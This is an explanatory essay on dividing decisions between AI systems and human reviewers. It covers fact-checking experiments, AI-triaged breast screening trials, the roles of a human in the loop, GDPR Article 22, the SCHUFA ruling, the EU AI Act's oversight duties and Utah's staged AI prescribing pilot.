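Suppose the AI gives each of 100 statements a 90 percent chance of being true. Accepting them all gives 90 right answers. People who see this estimate reject 12 statements, 4 of which are false. This corrects 4 errors and introduces 8, so they get 86 right, and V(0.9) is 0.86. The AI gives another 100 statements a 50 percent chance. It gets 50 of these right, while people, who can look things up, get 62 right. Over all 200 statements, the AI alone scores 140 and people with its estimates score 148. Automating the first 100 and leaving the second 100 to people scores 152.

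Someone who combined the AI's estimate, x, perfectly with other evidence would never score below max(x, 1 − x), because they could always follow the AI. Automation can therefore raise accuracy only where people combine the estimate and the other evidence badly, although it saves them time either way.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how the AI expresses it or what the AI does with the other cases. If that holds, a manager can show people the AI's estimate on every case, measure V, and predict the results of arrangements that nobody has tried.

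### Five ways to check facts

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested such predictions in a two-stage experiment. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw a calibrated estimate from GPT-4o, which had no web access.

People were less accurate than the AI alone would have been when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and more accurate when it was in between. For example, they were right 79 percent of the time when the estimate was 81 percent, and 64 percent of the time when it was 57 percent. The researchers used these results to design four new arrangements and predict their accuracy. In September they tested these and the original arrangement on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

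| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a rough estimate (24, 57 or 81 percent) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

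The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent. Showing people its estimate on every statement therefore produced augmentation without synergy, while both divided arrangements produced synergy. The larger margin over the AI alone was only 1.6 points, but it was statistically significant.

When the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing people the AI's estimates raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). So, at least for this task, handing over a case without the AI's estimate seems to lose little useful information, because the AI's estimates are least informative on the cases it is unsure about. Even a statistical formula that combined people's judgments with the AI's estimates on every statement was only 75.3 percent accurate.

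Dividing the statements also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every one with the AI's estimate. When the AI decided some statements alone, the average across all statements, including the automated ones, fell to 20 seconds if people saw the estimate on the rest and 16 seconds if they did not.

The predictions were furthest off for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think the statements that the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption behind V. The violation was small here because people and the AI mostly had different information. It could be larger where people and the AI study the same image, so a hospital should test a way of dividing cases before relying on its predicted performance.

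People did worse than the AI on the confident statements mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16 percent were false. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's slight underweighting of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiology experiment also favoured delegation, although the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better and distrust outside advice more. A manager can decide what to automate without knowing which error people are making, because V includes the losses from both.

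### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an AI could select the mammograms that need a second reading. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

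In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI decided only which ones a second radiologist would also read. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45 percent reduction, close to the 44 percent the trial reported.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main outcome, the number of *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

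| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in the rate of interval cancers, and it did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The 12 percent reduction that ecancer reports could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

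The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Somewhat reassuringly, the share rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which are more often harmless. Evidence on deaths would better show whether finding the extra cancers helps women, but *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that no trial of AI in screening has produced any yet.

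MASAI cannot show synergy because it had no AI-only group. It also cannot separate the effect of dividing the cases from the effect of the marks on the images, which are a form of assistance. It does show that one programme, with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, could cut reading by almost half without a detectable loss of safety. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

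A Spanish trial came closer to full delegation. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), an AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself, and two radiologists read the others with its help. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, which allowed a direct comparison and protected the women if the AI was wrong. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 64 percent and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. But it called back 15 percent more women for further tests, so it failed to meet the trial's standard for recalls.

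### What better machines leave for people

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and programs. They used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at managing the machines, and noted that teams that included people had outplayed one of the strongest chess computers of the time.

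The amateurs of 2005 won because their chess programs still made mistakes that careful people could find. Today, a person who overrides a leading program is much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a person has little chance to show any benefit.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far fact-checking has moved in the same direction. They kept the V they measured in 2024 and, for 5,000 of the statements, replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026.

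| Predicted accuracy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Of 1,000 statements, people would still judge 139 and add only three or four correct answers. At 45 seconds each, that is nearly two hours of work. The harm from involving people in the wrong way has also grown. Letting them decide everything raises accuracy by almost a point with GPT-4o but lowers it by more than three with Sol.

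These are projections, since nobody has tested people with Sol on this task, and they may well overstate how much people would contribute. GPT-4o had no web access, so participants who searched could find facts it lacked. Sol can read the same pages, and people with a search engine may also struggle with the statements on which its confidence is still low after a search. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If the same proportion held for the rest, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5 percent than 14, which would leave people even less to correct.

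A machine can also improve without getting better at what people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a program that reads mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. But the figure stayed at about 45 percent for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of these may have been invisible at screening, so no program could have found them. Still, the update made the program better able to replace a radiologist without improving its ability to find cancers that radiologists miss. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring, like Byun and Wilder, suggests training AI to supply what people lack.

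### Confident errors and changing conditions

When an AI decides the cases it is confident about without human review, nobody catches its mistakes on them. If the AI is calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 statements that it rates 95 percent likely to be true are false. People who reviewed these statements alongside the AI's estimates might catch some of the 50, but if they judged fewer than 95 percent of the statements correctly, they would introduce more errors than they removed.

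That comparison treats all errors as equal, but a hospital comparing automation with assistance can weight errors by seriousness. Raghu and colleagues also let a planner count an algorithm's errors more heavily than a doctor's. Even with a very heavy penalty, the algorithm would still be assigned some of the eye photographs, because it made no errors on a large group of them.

In breast screening, confident errors by AI seem to be rare, and radiologists miss most of the same cancers. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* examined 1,254 breast cancers and found that an AI had given 26 of them its lowest risk score. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening, and the other 23 were interval cancers. A later Norwegian analysis, described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), suggests that AI triage could reduce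 human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers found at screening. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the programme uses the time it saves.

A system that divides cases can also use only the information in its data. The software in the emergency department, for example, might admit the patient with kidney disease without consulting the doctor who knows about the disease. Delegation works best when the machine's data include the reasons to doubt its output, but the data often lack contextual information.

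The best division can also change after a system goes into use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google tried its mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the AI's scores differed enough from those in earlier data that its cut-off needed resetting. People's accuracy can change too, sometimes within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of cancer-free mammograms early in the morning and 72 percent late in the morning.

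Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and hands over fewer cases when the expert's accuracy slips. It outperformed a fixed rule in tests with simulated experts. To do the same in a clinic, it would need quick feedback on the expert's mistakes, but a missed breast cancer may take two years to appear. The system also gets data on the expert only from the cases it hands over, so it could fail to detect that the expert had become better than the machine at the cases the machine keeps.

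### A job made of hard cases

Delegation gives people a different job from the one in which researchers measured their accuracy. Raghu and colleagues used doctors' grades for the full range of photographs, so their 3.5 percent error rate assumes that doctors would do as well if they graded only difficult ones all day. The fact-checking experiment partly tested this assumption, because participants in the divided arrangements saw only statements that the AI was unsure about. They did about as well as predicted, but they judged only eight such statements under each arrangement, too few to tire them.

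Under the AI strategy in the Spanish trial, women whom the AI cleared could not be called back, so all the extra recalls came from the riskier examinations that radiologists still read. The marks on the images may have prompted these recalls, or the radiologists may have become quicker to suspect cancer because they knew that the AI had removed the safest examinations.

Beginners may lose the most, since they learn what a healthy breast looks like from the ordinary mammograms that the AI would handle. A hospital could send people a random sample of the cases that the AI would normally keep, which would give beginners practice and show how people now perform on them. But the sample would be a weak check on rare errors. If the AI missed one cancer in every 2,000 mammograms it cleared, a random sample of 200 would include no missed cancers about 90 percent of the time.

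## Reasons other than accuracy for keeping a person, and what the law requires

When a machine decides a type of case better than people do, leaving those cases to it saves time and prevents errors. Lawmakers may still want a person involved, because a person can add more to a decision than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for a human in the loop and complain that policymakers who require a human rarely specify which role they intend.

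| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the decision | A doctor knows that a treatment's risk score assumes blood transfusions, which this patient refuses on religious grounds |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence |
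| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge, rather than a program, hears and sentences a defendant |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | A physician has the final say on treatment and the legal responsibility for it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | An agency adds a reviewer who ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each trade that a high-speed program proposes |
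| Warm body | Keep a job | A firm keeps a driver in a truck that drives itself |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's figures into a program and explains the result |

Michigan's unemployment agency showed what can happen when nobody is responsible for correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Without human involvement, its MIDAS software accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that they often did not check. If they did not reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

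A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. A person who is there to justify decisions must understand how the machine reached them, but does not need the power to change them. A person who is there only to take the blame needs neither. A rule that requires only "human involvement" therefore permits very different arrangements.

Correcting an algorithm and being accountable for the decision can also conflict when one person has both roles. Many American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they supply controlled drugs such as opioids. Appriss, the company behind one such score, NarxCare, insists that it does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, which leaves the doctor to correct its mistakes. Researchers worry that the score can mark cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor collecting drugs, a mistake that a doctor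 who knows about the cancer could spot. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so refusing the drug is safer for the doctor even when it is worse for the patient. A state could encourage doctors to correct the score by protecting those who record a good reason for overruling it, although this would also make it harder to prosecute reckless doctors.

People may also give one reason for keeping a person when they have another. Truck drivers who want to keep their jobs can argue that they will catch the software's errors. Frank Pasquale defends such jobs more openly, arguing that meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to the government of their communities, and that wages sustain the spending the economy depends on. Legislators can weigh that argument against the cost of shipping and the number of accidents. If they hear only the argument about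 errors, they may overlook that better software might prevent more accidents than a driver would.

### People who only appear to decide

A person can seem to be making a decision without having any influence on it. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, treat appearance and influence as separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | Somebody has real influence | Nobody has real influence |
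|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be involved | A judge hears a case in court | A clerk can only repeat what the computer allows |
| No person appears to be involved | A delivery robot seems to drive itself while a distant worker sends it directions | A machine draws lottery numbers |

A clerk at a car registration office tells an applicant that the insurance card on their phone won't do and that only a paper card is accepted. Because a person delivers this news, the applicant may think a good argument could change the outcome, but the clerk has no authority to make exceptions. This arrangement wastes the applicant's effort and obscures who could help. It also makes public debate harder, since voters cannot decide whether they want a decision automated if they do not know that it already is.

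Appearances can still have some value. Many people think that a person should deliver the news that a patient is dying, even if a program made the prediction. Courts also require judges to step aside when they would merely appear biased, because people need to trust the process. But the same need for trust gives organisations a reason to employ people who have no real influence on decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved in them.

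Someone with little control can still take most of the blame. M. C. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the technology or on the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

After the collision of the USS *John S. McCain*, the Navy charged its captain with homicide. According to reporting that Crootof and colleagues cite, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the navigation system faced any known consequences. The Navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers, though it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical wheels and throttles. The captain was not simply a scapegoat, because he chose to run the system in manual mode. But focusing on him doesn't fix the confusing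 controls, which a new captain would inherit.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies how such arrangements fail and finds that the causes are often outside the person's control. It recommends that British and European law assign responsibility according to what each arrangement allows the person to do.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain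 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities say an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. Their guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote, requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture" and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

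In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a harder case, in which the score and the final decision came from different organisations. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a low credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the bank decided whether to lend. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

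According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the court had two main reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Second, SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the applicant this information, and the bank could hardly have explained a formula it did not have. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the court also held Article 22 to be a prohibition in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it. Credit scoring remains legal where one of the exceptions applies.

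After SCHUFA, the legal outcome depends on how the person and the algorithm work together in practice, whoever the bank's procedures name as the decision-maker. But the court set no threshold for the rate of agreement between them, and a high rate can have more than one explanation. If loan officers refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, they may be copying the score, or they may have studied each file and found that the score was nearly always right.

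Suppose the bank then tells its officers to approve another 200 of these applicants at random. The score would have less influence on the result, and the bank would make worse loans. Random approval would be no more meaningful than automatic refusal, so it should not satisfy the data protection authorities. To distinguish real oversight from either practice, a regulator has to find out what the officers read, how long they spend on each file and whether they are free to disagree with the score.

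### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, a *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

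These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a group of uses that, according to the National Law Review, includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

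Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. Providers had to make oversight possible, while the organisations using the system only had to follow the provider's instructions. The adopted Act partly meets this objection in Article 26, which requires those organisations, called *deployers*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

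Knowing about automation bias may not do much to prevent it. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could fail, but most still followed its wrong instructions. Neither article specifies how to measure whether an overseer catches errors. Technical standards could do so, but they are late, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the duties.

Article 14 is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, generally requiring at least two people to confirm a match separately. The second person adds protection only if they reject some lookalikes that the first person accepts.

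### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases, although the evidence suggests that people cannot do this. Because the policies nonetheless make an algorithm look safe, they help agencies justify faulty or controversial tools and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those tools cause.

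One of Green's cases is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court called the score "merely one tool available to a court" and stressed that judges could reject parts of it. The court approved the score because of this safeguard, which works only if judges can reliably tell which parts to reject.

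Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

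People sometimes oversee algorithms successfully, so the claim that they cannot is a little too broad. A minority of the bail judges did better than their algorithm, and the child-welfare screeners could tell some faulty scores from sound ones. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided, against his orders, that a computer's warning of American missiles was probably false, and he was right. Green's proposal allows for such cases, because an agency could present evidence that its staff catch errors.

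The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad tools is harder to establish, since an agency might have bought the same tool without the rules. Green's remedy also delays useful algorithms. While the public reviews one, officials go on making the same decisions without it, and nobody requires evidence that they make them well. An agency's justification should therefore compare the proposed system with current practice as well as with an ideal.

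### The case for a human decision

The best reply to Green is that people may be entitled to a human decision even if a machine would make a more accurate one. In the strong form of this argument, a human decision is valuable in itself. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson base it on equality, arguing that those who judge should be able to imagine changing places with those they judge. Unlike a program, a judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant. Better predictions would not remove this difference, so evidence about accuracy cannot refute the argument.

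Critics reply that a human decision can also be degrading. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the strong view "neo-Luddite". A defendant detained by a prejudiced judge has not obviously received more respect than one released by an accurate algorithm. Insisting on a human decision may also harm other people, for example if the judge releases someone dangerous whom the algorithm would have detained. The argument for human decisions is most persuasive in cases such as sentencing, where the judge has to decide what someone deserves, and has little force when software predicts which sewers need repair.

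A weaker form of the argument depends on what the official does. Somebody affected by a serious decision should be able to tell their side, hear reasons and reach an official who can change the result. On this view, people still have a claim to be heard even if existing overseers perform poorly, and that poor performance is a reason to give overseers more time and authority.

The weaker argument also does not require a person in every case. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and has 500 hours of staff time to review them. If staff review every decision, they have three minutes for each. If an algorithm decides first and staff review only the 200 decisions that people contest, they have two and a half hours for each. People who contest a decision can also supply information the algorithm lacked, such as the reason for a missed payment.

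This arrangement fails if people don't know they need to object. In Michigan, an accusation could stand because somebody had not checked a mailbox. People who are ill, poor or unfamiliar with the language may also be less likely to appeal, even when the decision is wrong. An agency that relies on appeals therefore has to make sure its notices arrive, and should review some of the decisions that nobody contests.

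### Rules for the whole system

Crootof and colleagues recommend that regulators stop treating adding a person as a solution, a mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap. They recommend writing rules that cover the person, the machine and the workplace together, and offer three American models for such rules.

Railway rules are the most detailed. Companies designing systems that stop trains automatically must allow for the operator's limited memory and capacity to process information. They must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give adequate warning before the operator has to act, and provide timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. Displays may use no more than seven colours, and urgent information belongs in the centre of the operator's view. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them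 with experience.

After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began requiring certain applicants for reactor permits to submit a control-room design based on current research into human performance. Its regulations are general, but they refer to 563 pages of separate guidelines on alarms, displays and workstations. Applicants must also have a programme for improving emergency procedures and operator training.

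The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of certain medical devices, such as machines that compress a patient's chest, to test whether the intended users can operate them effectively. Its guidance leaves most of the design to the maker but draws attention to the conditions of use, which may include reading the screen in poor light or operating the device in a moving vehicle.

A regulator might begin by defining the emergency doctor's role as correcting errors the software makes because facts are missing from the patient's record. The hospital would then test doctors and software together on past cases, including some with such errors. The results would help the hospital decide how many patients one doctor can check in a shift and what training doctors need. Once the software was in use, the hospital would record each override, the reason for it and what happened to the patient. It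 would repeat the test as the doctors and the software changed.

Crootof and colleagues call the three American models successful, but describe the rules without comparing accident rates with and without them. Train crashes are also easy to count, while there is no agreed measure of dignity or fairness. Where a full set of rules would cost too much, Crootof and colleagues suggest that audits, performance standards for the algorithm or a right to contest decisions may achieve more than a person in the loop.

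### Utah's staged review

A pilot in Utah reduces human review as an AI prescribes for more patients. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) that the state has let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit since 5 October. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

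In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the physician can correct it only after the decision, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a heart drug. By the third, no physician checks most patients' cases, and the weekly sample serves mainly to monitor the AI. "Physicians review the AI" would be true of all three stages, but the protection for an individual patient would differ greatly.

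The early stages can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Finding none among 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6 percent. The weekly sample would usually miss rare errors, as would random checks on mammograms that an AI has cleared.

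These calculations assume that the physicians recognise every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a prescription they would never have written. Utah could test for this by having physicians prescribe for some of the early patients before they see the AI's recommendation. The number of patients treated does not by itself show that the AI is safe, so the stages would also be a stronger safeguard if the state fixed in advance how many errors would delay the next stage or bring back full review.

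### Making human control testable

Governments still treat human control as a principle. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, reports Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that people must always keep control. Burnham was concerned partly with AI that might improve itself without human direction, a larger problem than how a clerk uses a credit score. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement that covers human oversight and independent checks.

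A government could claim to have followed this principle with any of the arrangements described above, including the powerless clerk. To make the principle testable, the government would have to specify which decisions it covers, what role the person has in each, and what result would count as failure.

The corrective role is the easiest to test. An agency can slip cases with known errors into a reviewer's work and remove them before they affect anyone. It should do this sparingly, because a reviewer who sees planted errors often may become more alert than usual. The agency also has to count the correct decisions that the reviewer makes wrong. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors corrects 80 decisions. But if the reviewer also changes 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, 98 more become wrong. Errors then rise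 from 200 to 218, and the review is justified only if the errors it catches are more serious than the ones it adds, or if the reviewer has some other role.

An investigator can test accountability by checking whether the person who would take the blame had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. An agency can test the dignitary and justificatory roles by following a sample of people who contest decisions and recording how many reached an official who could help, and how many received reasons that addressed what they had said. As with the loan officers, the share of decisions that officials change is weak evidence by itself of how well they review cases, so somebody independent has to re-examine a sample of the contested cases.
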